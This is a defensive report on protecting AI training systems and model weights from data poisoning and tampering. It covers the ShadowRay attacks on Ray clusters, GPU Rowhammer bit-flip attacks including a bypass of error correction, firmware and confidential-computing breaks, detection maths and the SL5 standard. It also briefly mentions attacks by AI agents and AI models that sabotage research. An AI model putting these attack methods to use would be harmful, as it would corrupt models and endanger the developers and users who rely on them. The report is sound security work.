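Ray is an open-source framework that runs large jobs, such as training a model, across many machines. By default, anyone who could reach its control page could run any code on those machines by submitting it as a job. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains that Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considered this a feature because it expected users to keep Ray inside a protected network. When researchers reported it as a flaw in 2023, Anyscale disputed the report. Many security scanners skip disputed flaws, so their users got no warning.

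MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them already running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the attackers remote control. The machines also exposed database passwords and Hugging Face tokens. Some of the tokens would have let a thief overwrite published models. Oligo warned that an intruder could tamper with models during training, but did not report that anyone had.

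In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a later, larger campaign. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first study. The count includes decoys, and the researchers confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to start their code on every machine in a cluster. At one company, they reached a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. If they could write to that drive, they could have poisoned the data.

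These attackers also wanted money. They often stopped legitimate jobs to free processors for mining, which can interrupt a training run but does not change what the model learns. Oligo did not report altered data or weights in either account, but it also did not mention comparing the victims' files with trusted copies, so this is only weak evidence that nothing was altered. Criminals do have less reason to poison a model, because mining earns money for every hour it runs and a poisoned model is useful only to someone with a plan for it. Banerjee and Aarne left ordinary criminals off their list of likely poisoners for a similar reason. A state could have used the same open control pages, though.

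Anyscale has since added token authentication, which requires users to present a secret token to use Ray's control page. The feature was still optional when Anyscale discussed a later flaw, but the company said it was working to make it the default.

### How often companies lack access controls

Many other AI servers are easy to reach. *Off Guard* (Cohen and Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the public internet, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default master key or needed no login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a broader search that found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind an HTTP login. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because an application can have its own login page.

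IBM (2026) published survey results from 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach of an AI model or application, compared with 13% in IBM (2025). The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each.

In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, down from 97% the year before. Across the whole 2026 sample, 40% said they used access controls on AI models and data. Organisations without such controls therefore seem over-represented among those with AI breaches, although the two questions may not have measured exactly the same thing.

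Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that the sample was not random, that the organisations reported on themselves, and that IBM sells some of the products its findings favour. Each year's sample also contains different companies, so the rise from 13% may partly reflect who took part. Because every organisation in the survey had suffered a breach of some kind, the figures do not show how common AI breaches are among all companies.

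The same article reports that breaches take an average of 247 days to identify and contain. That average covers all breaches, not only those involving AI, but a developer could train and release a model in that time.

Outside hosts add to the exposure, because a customer that secures all its own servers still depends on the security of the host's. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) mentions a breach at Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

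### Limiting where an intruder can go

Network segmentation divides a network into zones, with firewalls that block all traffic between zones except what each task needs. A company could put its gateway in one zone and its training cluster and datasets in another. The gateway has to reach the models but not the training data, so the firewall can block its connections to the data. An intruder on the gateway would then have to break into another system to reach the data. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend putting a firewall around a Ray cluster and a login in front of its control page.

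Segmentation does not separate programs that share a machine. The Kestra attackers read other programs' passwords through the software that managed them all, so the traffic never crossed a firewall. Cloud storage can also be a gap, because a stolen key may work from anywhere. The company can prevent this by making the storage accept connections only from the training zone.

Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to steal data or control a machine remotely. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only the addresses a server needs. In the LiteLLM case, this could have stopped all three methods used to send out the stolen keys. It would also have stopped the remote-control programs on many Ray clusters, which connected out to the attackers.

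These limits have gaps too. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers downloaded their malware from GitLab and later GitHub, sites that many developers have to allow. They could also submit commands through Ray's control page and read the results there, without opening their own outgoing connection.

Limits on outgoing data also help less against poisoning than against theft. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes, and copying that much data out of a network is hard to hide. Poisoned documents would be coming into the network, and they can be much smaller. The 250 used in the experiment by Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens, or less than 2 megabytes at four bytes per token.

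### Recognising an intruder

Signature detection, one of the two main types of intrusion detection, compares files and connections with a list of known threats, such as the hash of a mining program or the address of an attacker's server. It is fast and causes few false alarms, but it misses anything not on the list. Microsoft noted that one program from the LiteLLM attacks was missing from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. When Lumelsky and Elbaz checked a miner from the Ray campaign, 28 of 65 products recognised it. Blocking known addresses also works only briefly, since the attackers replaced a closed GitHub account within two hours.

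Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour, so it can catch a program that nobody has seen before. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on a mining attack in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*. According to Rankiteo's *LiteLLM*, the attackers guessed their way into a LiteLLM server, and software from the security company Darktrace detected its unusual connections to mining services.

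Monitoring for unusual activity works best on servers with a narrow job. A gateway mostly forwards requests, so a new command shell stands out. Intrusions are harder to spot on a training cluster, where researchers often run new code and the load varies with their experiments. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers exploited this by writing code that claimed only about 60% of a cluster's processors. They also hid their use of the graphics chips from Ray, whose control page showed 0% use while a miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory. Monitoring software that measured the chips directly could have detected the discrepancy.

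Anomaly detection can also learn the wrong baseline. Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect that the campaign had been running since September 2024, more than a year before they found it. A company that installed its monitoring during that time might have recorded the miner's activity as normal.

File-change alerts rely on stored hashes of files that should stay the same. Monitoring software recomputes the hashes regularly, or whenever a program writes to a file, and raises an alert if one differs from the stored value. This would have caught the new start-up code in RAGFlow, and it can also protect finished datasets and served weights. It is less useful for datasets that staff are still editing, and it misses programs that exist only in memory, as some of the miners in the first Ray campaign did.

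### Logs that administrators cannot erase

An intruder who gains administrator rights on a machine can usually delete its records of the break-in. To preserve a copy, each machine can send its log entries immediately to write-once storage on a separate system with different administrators.

The log can also use a chain of hashes, in which each entry e(i) gets a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash, h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)). Changing or deleting one entry then breaks every later link. Someone with full control of the log could still recompute the later hashes or cut off the newest entries, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.

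Read access to the logs should also be limited. In the Ray attacks, intruders used error messages in the job history to debug their code. Oligo warned that saved command histories on compromised machines could contain passwords. Each machine should therefore be able to add entries to the central log but not read them.

Once intruders control a machine, they can make it send false log entries or none at all, but they cannot remove the entries it sent before. Investigators may later need those earlier entries to decide whether a change was deliberate.

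### Events that would suggest poisoning

Most of the signs in these cases point to theft or mining. A developer worried about poisoning needs additional alerts for changes to data, training jobs and models:

| Event | Possible innocent explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes to a finished dataset outside a scheduled release | An engineer is deleting a user's data on request | Whether anyone approved the change |
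| An unknown account starts a training job | A new employee or automated service | Who created the account |
| The hash of a served model has changed | Staff converted the weights to a smaller format | The release log and the signed checkpoint |
| An account outside the data team opens the filter code | A colleague is looking for a fault | What else the account opened |
| A training job reads a file that is not in the approved dataset | A researcher is testing new data | Whether the resulting model could reach users |
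| A server stops sending log entries | A network failure | The server itself, through a separate connection |

A changed hash is probably the clearest of these warnings, because finished weights should change only when the company releases a new version. The alert for unknown accounts doesn't work on a Ray cluster without a login, because every job is anonymous and the monitoring software has no list of permitted users to check it against.

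### Why most alerts are false

Even accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems record a million events, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts are real.

If p is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). Raising d to 100% hardly helps here, since only 10 of 1,010 alerts, or about 1%, would be real. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

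At ten minutes per alert, checking all 1,010 would take one person about 168 hours, or four working weeks. If the million events came from a single day, the company would need 21 people doing nothing else. Tired staff may start closing alerts without checking them properly.

Automatic responses are faster but can interrupt legitimate work. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes attacks by AI agents as noisy and working at machine speed, and links nine recent incidents at AI developer platforms to this trend. A company could respond at the same speed by disconnecting any server that triggers an alert, but with the figures above, this would interrupt about a hundred legitimate tasks for every malicious one.

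Microsoft suggests prioritizing cases where several signs occur together, such as a gateway that starts a shell, reads passwords and contacts an unfamiliar address. If two detectors had the rates above and their errors were independent, only about one harmless event in a million would trigger both. Together they would catch about 9.8 of the 10 malicious events, so roughly 90% of the combined alerts would be real. In practice, false alarms often coincide. For example, an engineer repairing a server at night may open a shell and download a tool from a new address. If 10% of the first detector's false alarms also triggered the second, there would be 100 false combined alerts, and only 9% of all combined alerts would be real.

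A company can also watch a smaller set of events. Suppose staff write to finished datasets 200 times a month, and one write is malicious. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector would produce about two false alerts, and about a third of its alerts would be real. Restricting who can write to the data also helps monitoring, because there are fewer harmless events to mistake for an attack.

Defenders also have an advantage against intruders who cause many suspicious events. A stricter detector might catch only half of malicious events but wrongly flag one harmless event in 100,000. From the original million events, ten of them malicious, it would raise about 5 real and 10 false alerts. If all ten malicious events came from one intruder and the detector's misses were independent, the chance of missing every one would be about 0.1%. However, a poisoner who needs only one write to a dataset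 would escape this detector half the time.

### When the poisoner is allowed to upload

Monitoring is weakest when the poison comes from someone with permission to add data. Suppose a contractor sends a developer 10,000 example answers every Friday, and one week an employee of the contractor hides a backdoor in 250 of them. The batch is the normal size and arrives from the usual account, at the usual time, in the usual folder. The developer's staff approve it and store its hash, and the next scheduled training job reads it. None of this would trigger any of the alerts in the table.

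Intrusion detection examines who did what and when, all of which is normal here. Finding the poison would require examining the answers themselves, which data-level defences do. Web crawls have the same problem, because a crawler is supposed to write millions of unfamiliar pages to storage, and saving a poisoned page produces the same kind of event as saving a harmless one.

An outsider with a stolen contractor password is somewhat easier to catch, because the login may come from an unfamiliar place or at an odd hour. But the outsider could also break into the contractor's computers and alter the answers before an honest employee uploads them. Only monitoring at the contractor could detect that break-in, so the developer would have to require such monitoring in the contract.

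## Bit flips in GPU memory: hardening the hardware

To train a model or answer users, a server has to copy the model's weights from storage into its GPUs' memory. An attacker who can alter that memory can change the model's behaviour without changing any file. Researchers have done this by running an ordinary program that disturbs the memory electrically, and by using the small processors that help run a server.

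These attacks corrupt the weights and leave the training data untouched, so data-level defences cannot detect them. They are not data poisoning, even if the model's behaviour looks the same to a user.

### How reading one row of memory can change another

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds or so. To read any data, the chip has to open the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the charge in the neighbouring rows. If a program opens a row often enough before the next refresh, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This attack, called Rowhammer, works even if the program doesn't have permission to write to the row that changes.

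Flipping one bit can greatly change a weight because of how computers store it. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f, and the size of the weight is 2^(e−15) × (1 + f/1024). A weight of 0.5 has e = 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the first exponent bit flips, e becomes 30 and the weight becomes 32,768. If the last fraction bit flips, the weight becomes only about 0.5005.

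A model multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. A weight of 32,768 among thousands of weights near zero can dominate the sum, and the error then carries into every later layer.

### The GPUHammer experiment

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on a separate graphics card for the first time. The card was NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation model with 48 gigabytes of memory that cloud companies also rent out. GPU memory responds about four times more slowly than ordinary computer memory, so a simple program could open rows only about 100,000 times per refresh period. Running many threads in parallel brought the count close to the maximum of 500,000.

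They also had to defeat a built-in defence that tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early. They overwhelmed the tracker by cycling through as many as 24 rows. This still opened each row about 21,000 times per refresh period, enough to flip some bits.

The researchers found eight flippable bits in the four sections of memory they tested. With a single flip, they reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% (Osborne, 2026, *AI's hidden attack surface*). The experiment did not cover language models, but they also depend on long sums of weights and inputs.

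The attacker doesn't need administrator rights, but does need to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company lets customers take turns on one card. The attacker first hammers their own memory to find weak cells, then arranges for the victim's weights to be stored there. The attack also requires error correction to be off, and some cloud companies let customers disable it.

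This attack sabotages a model rather than planting a backdoor, which would require flipping particular bits. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that planted backdoors this way, but with only eight weak cells, an attacker has little choice of which bits to flip. The researchers also saw no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, so the result does not show that large training clusters are vulnerable.

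### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits computed from the data and uses them to check the data when a program reads it. On cards like the A6000, it seems to store two extra bytes for every 32, which takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. GPUHammer reports a slowdown of up to about 10% when running AI models with ECC. ECC can correct any single flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but with three or more it can make a wrong correction without reporting an error.

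That was enough to stop GPUHammer, and NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then got past ECC with a stronger attack in *GPUThor*. They found that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so they could hammer the rows next to their target much harder in between. On the A6000 with ECC off, this raised the number of flips from 16 per gigabyte to 114,488.

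The higher number gives an attacker many more weights to choose from. If the weak cells are spread evenly, GPUHammer could flip about 416 bits in a 26-gigabyte model with 13 billion parameters. One in 16 of those, or 26, would be the top exponent bit of a weight. At GPUThor's rate, the figure is about 186,000.

With ECC on, the new attack caused about one error an hour that the card could detect but not correct. Each error stops all work on the card until someone resets it. Recovery in a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep the card out of use up to a third of the time. After nine of these errors in one section of memory, the card reports itself as defective.

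The researchers also gained full control of the machine when ECC was on. The card takes about ten milliseconds to stop after it detects a double error, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data during that time. An attacker with full control can rewrite the weights directly, without flipping more bits. They can also rewrite any training data that the machine has permission to change, so a hardware attack could lead to data poisoning.

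NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* reports that the company still advises customers to turn on ECC, restrict untrusted programs, limit which devices can access memory directly and monitor error counts. Monitoring is useful because the card counts the errors it corrects. Single flips are far more common than double ones, so an attack should produce a burst of corrected errors before it succeeds.

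### The research behind CNN's report

On 29 October 2026, CNN published *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The research comes from *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report by Eclypsium, which sells security products for hardware and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device). NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026).

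The researchers changed a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another demonstration, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The Taiwanese site Yam News reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (2026) that, according to Eclypsium, the attack takes less than a minute and users would not notice it. Both demonstrations are examples of model subversion because the altered models still gave plausible answers.

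*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) describes an attack that can change a model's weights without Rowhammer. The attacker needs access to either the data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, or the baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators manage a server remotely. Certain protective settings also have to be off. The attacker can then use the data processing unit to read and change the code and data in the server's memory. ECC would not help, because the memory computes new check bits for the altered weights as it does for any write.

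An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this kind of attack. Eclypsium says the problem is not specific to NVIDIA and that the protections work only if operators configure them properly. Two outside hardware experts whom CNN consulted found the results credible. NVIDIA and Eclypsium therefore mostly disagree about how serious the threat is in practice, which depends on how many operators leave the protections off, and the demonstrations did not measure that.

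Eclypsium also warns that a small change could make a coding model choose unsafe software packages or weaken security checks (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). This would resemble the poisoned coding model in the 2028 story, except that there would be no poisoned code for investigators to find.

The usual check of a model file against its stored hash does not detect bit flips in GPU memory, because the file itself has not changed. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as explaining that the change happens after the normal checks have finished. The operator would have to check the weights in memory instead, using software that the attacker does not control.

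Restarting a model that serves users reloads the clean weights from storage, but an attacker who still controls the server can alter them again. The damage can last longer during training because the system writes the altered weights into the next checkpoint, which the developer then stores and hashes as if it were sound.

### Accidental faults during training

Hardware also corrupts data even without an attacker, for example when a chip has a manufacturing defect or a stray particle flips a bit. The most troublesome case is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error.

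Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to about 16,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72 of them, or one every 18 hours. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google similarly expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two.

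These numbers are probably too low, because a company can count only the corruption it finds. But the risk for a single GPU is small. Six cases among 16,000 GPUs in 54 days is about one per 400 years of GPU operation.

A random fault is unlikely to give a model a backdoor or a bias that serves anyone. It could make the weights worse or make the prediction error jump, and engineers can then return to an earlier checkpoint. Google also repeated computations exactly to find faulty machines, so repeatable training can help with maintenance as well as helping auditors detect tampering.

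### How confidential computing works

Encryption usually protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects the data while the computer is working on it, even from the people who run the server. The main unit is a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the physical processor isolates from everything else on the server.

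*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's version cannot work alone and relies on similar features in the server's main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. A developer who wants to run a model on someone else's server would go through roughly these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service that the server's operator does not control.
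2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt that machine's memory, so administrators and other programs see only scrambled data.
3. During start-up, the system hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a hash chain, like the one that protects logs. The last hash in the chain is called the measurement.
4. The key service sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number and the measurement, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The GPU provides a similar report. This is remote attestation, and the random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.
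5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. If they match, it releases the key.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and sends them to the GPU through an encrypted connection.

If an intruder has replaced the approved software with a version that alters the weights, the measurement will differ and the server won't receive the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the server's operator should not have access to unencrypted weights or keys. The operator still has to keep the service running, and the developer has to trust whoever wrote the software that takes and checks the measurements.

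Isolation should also block attacks like Eclypsium's on the main processor's memory, since confidential computing treats attached devices as untrusted. It does less against Rowhammer, because NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs block outside access to their memory but do not encrypt it, and Rowhammer can flip bits without that access. The flip also doesn't change the start-up measurement, which the system takes before loading the weights.

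Standards for key release on approved hardware are still developing. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

### Slowdowns and known breaks

How much confidential computing slows a model depends heavily on how much data moves between chips. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for the largest model they tested. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, which affects large models less because they spend more of their time computing.

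Protection can make training on several GPUs far slower, because the GPUs exchange gradients at every step and each exchange must be encrypted and checked for tampering. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that with four protected GPUs, a training step took eight times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA says its later Blackwell GPUs encrypt these connections in hardware and run at nearly the same speed as without protection. If that holds for large clusters, it removes the main practical objection to protecting a training run.

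In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks this protection. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used these patterns to recover the secret keys used to sign attestation reports.

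With those keys, an attacker can forge a report that a machine is protected when it isn't. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the main processor. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. The attack requires someone to open the server, so confidential computing offers the least protection against the data center's owner.

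Outsiders also find it hard to look for other flaws. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, say that parts of NVIDIA's system are proprietary and some of its functions are undocumented. Customers therefore have to take some of NVIDIA's security claims on trust.

### What attestation can show about a training run

An attestation report shows only which software a machine started with. A developer can extend this to training by having the approved program hash everything it reads and writes. The protected machine could then sign a statement that program P started from weights with hash W, read a dataset with root hash D, and produced a checkpoint with hash W′.

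The hash D would reveal whether an insider had swapped a file on a temporary disk just before the job read it. An auditor could also check the signed statement in seconds instead of repeating the training steps.

However, the statement is only as reliable as the program. If the approved code reads a file without hashing it, poison in that file will not appear in the record. An attacker might also exploit a flaw in the program after it has been measured at start-up. Every machine in the cluster has to take part, because one unprotected machine could send altered gradients to all the others.

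Attestation, like a hash, cannot show that the data was clean. If the sealed dataset already contained poison, the protected machine would still train on it and sign a true statement that it had done so. If investigators later find the poisoned documents, that statement can help them identify which models were trained on them.

### Firmware, physical access and shared machines

Firmware starts before the operating system and can survive its reinstallation. A backdoor in the management controller of an NVIDIA DGX server could control the models and training datasets on that machine, according to Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware*. Eclypsium sells tools to detect such backdoors, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the controller does have very wide powers over the server.

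Operators can accept only firmware updates signed by the manufacturer, compare the installed firmware with the manufacturer's hashes, and check it again after repairs. They can also put management controllers on a separate network that researchers' accounts and public-facing servers cannot reach. An intruder attempting an attack like Eclypsium's would then have to break into the management network first.

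TEE.fail shows that physical access matters even for machines with encrypted memory. Locked cabinets, cameras and a second person at every repair make it harder to attach a device to the memory. Osborne warns that counterfeit chips have entered the global supply chain, so buyers also need to check where their parts came from.

Avoiding shared GPUs is probably the simplest protection against Rowhammer. If no other customer can run programs on the card, an outside attacker has to break into the developer's own systems before attempting the attack. Dedicated cards waste money when they sit idle, so a developer might reserve them for major training runs and for models that serve users. Even on a company's own cluster, a malicious package in one researcher's job could attack a colleague's.

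## The Security Level 5 standard: what it requires against poisoning

How many of these controls a company needs depends on which attackers it wants to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each is meant to stop, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. The budgets and team sizes below come from Banerjee and Aarne's summary.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Example |
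|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | A hobbyist, or an experienced hacker attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | A capable hacker group on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About 10 professionals with up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | About 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million |
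| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, so a company at SL2 has not prepared for someone like the ByteDance intern.

RAND's report is about the theft of model weights. Its list of 38 ways to attack a company leaves out poisoning, because poisoning is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. RAND also considered training data harder to protect than weights, since companies often scrape it from public sources or buy it. A company's security level is therefore a poor measure of how well it resists poisoning. Some measures, such as the insider programme at SL3, help against both threats, while others, such as the SL4 limit on how fast data can leave the weight storage, mainly hinder theft.

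Ranking attackers by their resources also works better for theft than for poisoning. The jailbreak text that reached DeepSeek through public code repositories came from one person, who never broke into the company. A developer could keep a foreign intelligence service from copying its weights and still collect poisoned text from a hobbyist's web page.

### Who wrote the standard

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. It wants AI companies to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but note that these people do not necessarily endorse the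 whole text.

The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), last updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in 10 families. The controls cover what a company must plan years ahead, mainly buildings, hardware and staff.

The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control requires organisations to check information moving between security zones for "unsanctioned information", but leaves the term for them to define. The standard defines it as adversarial content, including poisoning attempts.

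Unlike RAND's report, the standard aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Its list of critical assets includes inputs that an attacker could use to poison or backdoor a model, and the SL5 Task Force kept this wording in the June edition.

### How outside data gets in

Five of the 43 controls deal directly with poisoned or otherwise hostile inputs. Together they set up the following procedure:

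1. All outside data goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the company's internal systems.
2. Automated detectors screen it for poison, jailbreak attempts and other hostile content. This applies to text, code, images, audio and video, whatever the company plans to use them for, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data.
3. Data that passes can move to the internal systems. The company quarantines anything that the detectors flag or cannot process.
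4. People review the quarantined data, or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work.
5. The company keeps samples of the hostile content it finds, and records which version of the detector screened which data. When the detectors improve, it can scan old data again.

The standard probably has to allow companies to review only a sample of quarantined documents. Suppose a company collects 10 trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens each, and its detectors wrongly flag 0.1% of the documents. That puts 10 million harmless documents in quarantine. At one minute each, reading them all would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person.

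The larger weakness is that nobody has to review the data that passes, so a poisoned document that the detectors miss goes straight into the internal systems. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they list reliable detection as an open question. They require companies to fund research on it, but are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. No company can yet be confident of meeting the standard's goal for poisoned data from outside, however much it spends.

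### Protection inside the company

The internal network is not connected to outside networks, so an intruder could not reach its servers from the internet the way the attackers reached the Ray clusters. Training takes place in "Weight Enclaves", further isolated zones for the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code can run there, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively. These rules should make it much harder to secretly alter a training program, as the ByteDance intern's colleagues allege he did.

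Data preparation gets less protection. Systems that do not need access to the weights stay outside the enclaves, and these presumably include the data filters. Code outside the enclaves can run without a full human review if it is confined to an environment with few privileges. This exception is mainly there to let AI models run research experiments. Confinement should keep these experiments away from the filters, but none of the 43 controls specifically protects the filters or a finished dataset.

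The controls on staff also focus on weights. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations, especially those involving protected models and their encryption keys, but leave each company to decide whether changing a dataset counts as sensitive. They also sort jobs into five sensitivity levels by their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. An engineer who can edit the training data but not the weights might therefore face lighter vetting, unless the company classes its data systems as critical.

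The standard's requirements for buildings borrow from US rules for rooms where intelligence staff handle secrets. Which rules apply depends partly on whether the company is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. The AI chips must be able to block the rest of the server from accessing their memory, so that an intruder who controls the server cannot change the weights on the chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for this. Companies have to ask chip makers for such features early, because they take years to develop.

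### What version 0.1 leaves for later

This version of the standard lacks most of the ordinary controls that a very secure company needs. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add them from existing US government requirements for sensitive systems. They have also deferred measures aimed specifically at AI models that sabotage research, and have not decided how to test or certify the detectors.

The standard does not yet call for hashes of training datasets, records of where each document came from, planted poison to test the filters, or tests of finished models for backdoors. The ordinary controls may cover some of this, since the NIST catalogue has a general control for detecting unauthorised changes to information. Hashing a dataset also takes little preparation, so it makes sense to leave it out of a version about long-term planning.

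Leaving out records of where data came from makes less sense. Thiergart and colleagues chose their first controls because companies cannot add them at short notice, and companies cannot add these records at short notice either. A company that starts keeping them in 2028 may be unable to reconstruct the source of a page it collected in 2026. It would then have to train on data whose source it doesn't know or collect the data again.

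### RAND's baseline guide

A company that is years away from SL5 can start with RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide that lists practical measures and the risks each one reduces. It does not grade the measures by the type of attacker they can stop. For cloud systems used in training, the guide recommends firewalls, intrusion detection and network segmentation to reduce the risk of unauthorised access, supply chain attacks and the exhaustion of computing resources. Elsewhere it lists segmentation as a measure against "model skewing", in which an attacker distorts the mix of training data.

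The guide's design chapter mentions data poisoning by name in connection with three other measures:

- Backups that nobody can change, especially of logs.
- Checks that the company collects only valid and authorised data.
- Vetting of data vendors, along with checks of the model's outputs against trusted sources.

These measures cover both tampering inside the company and poison from outside, and most companies could start on them now. But the guide gives little detail. For example, it does not explain how to recognise valid data, which is the hardest part of the second measure. It also suggests keeping video and entry logs for computing facilities for 90 days, which looks too short for investigating poisoning. The companies in IBM's survey took an average of 247 days to find and contain a breach, and by then the record of who entered the room could be gone.

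### What the law requires

RAND's levels and the SL5 standard are voluntary. The clearest legal duty to defend against poisoning is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers of these systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. The article does not specify which controls to use, and a general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system.

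As passed in 2024, the Act applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the amended text for the current dates.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The article does not mention poisoning, but a developer would find it hard to call its security adequate if intruders could get into its training systems.

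California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised modification. This requirement covers a model swap but not poisoned data. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in its template for companies' safety policies.

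### Whether integrity still lacks a framework

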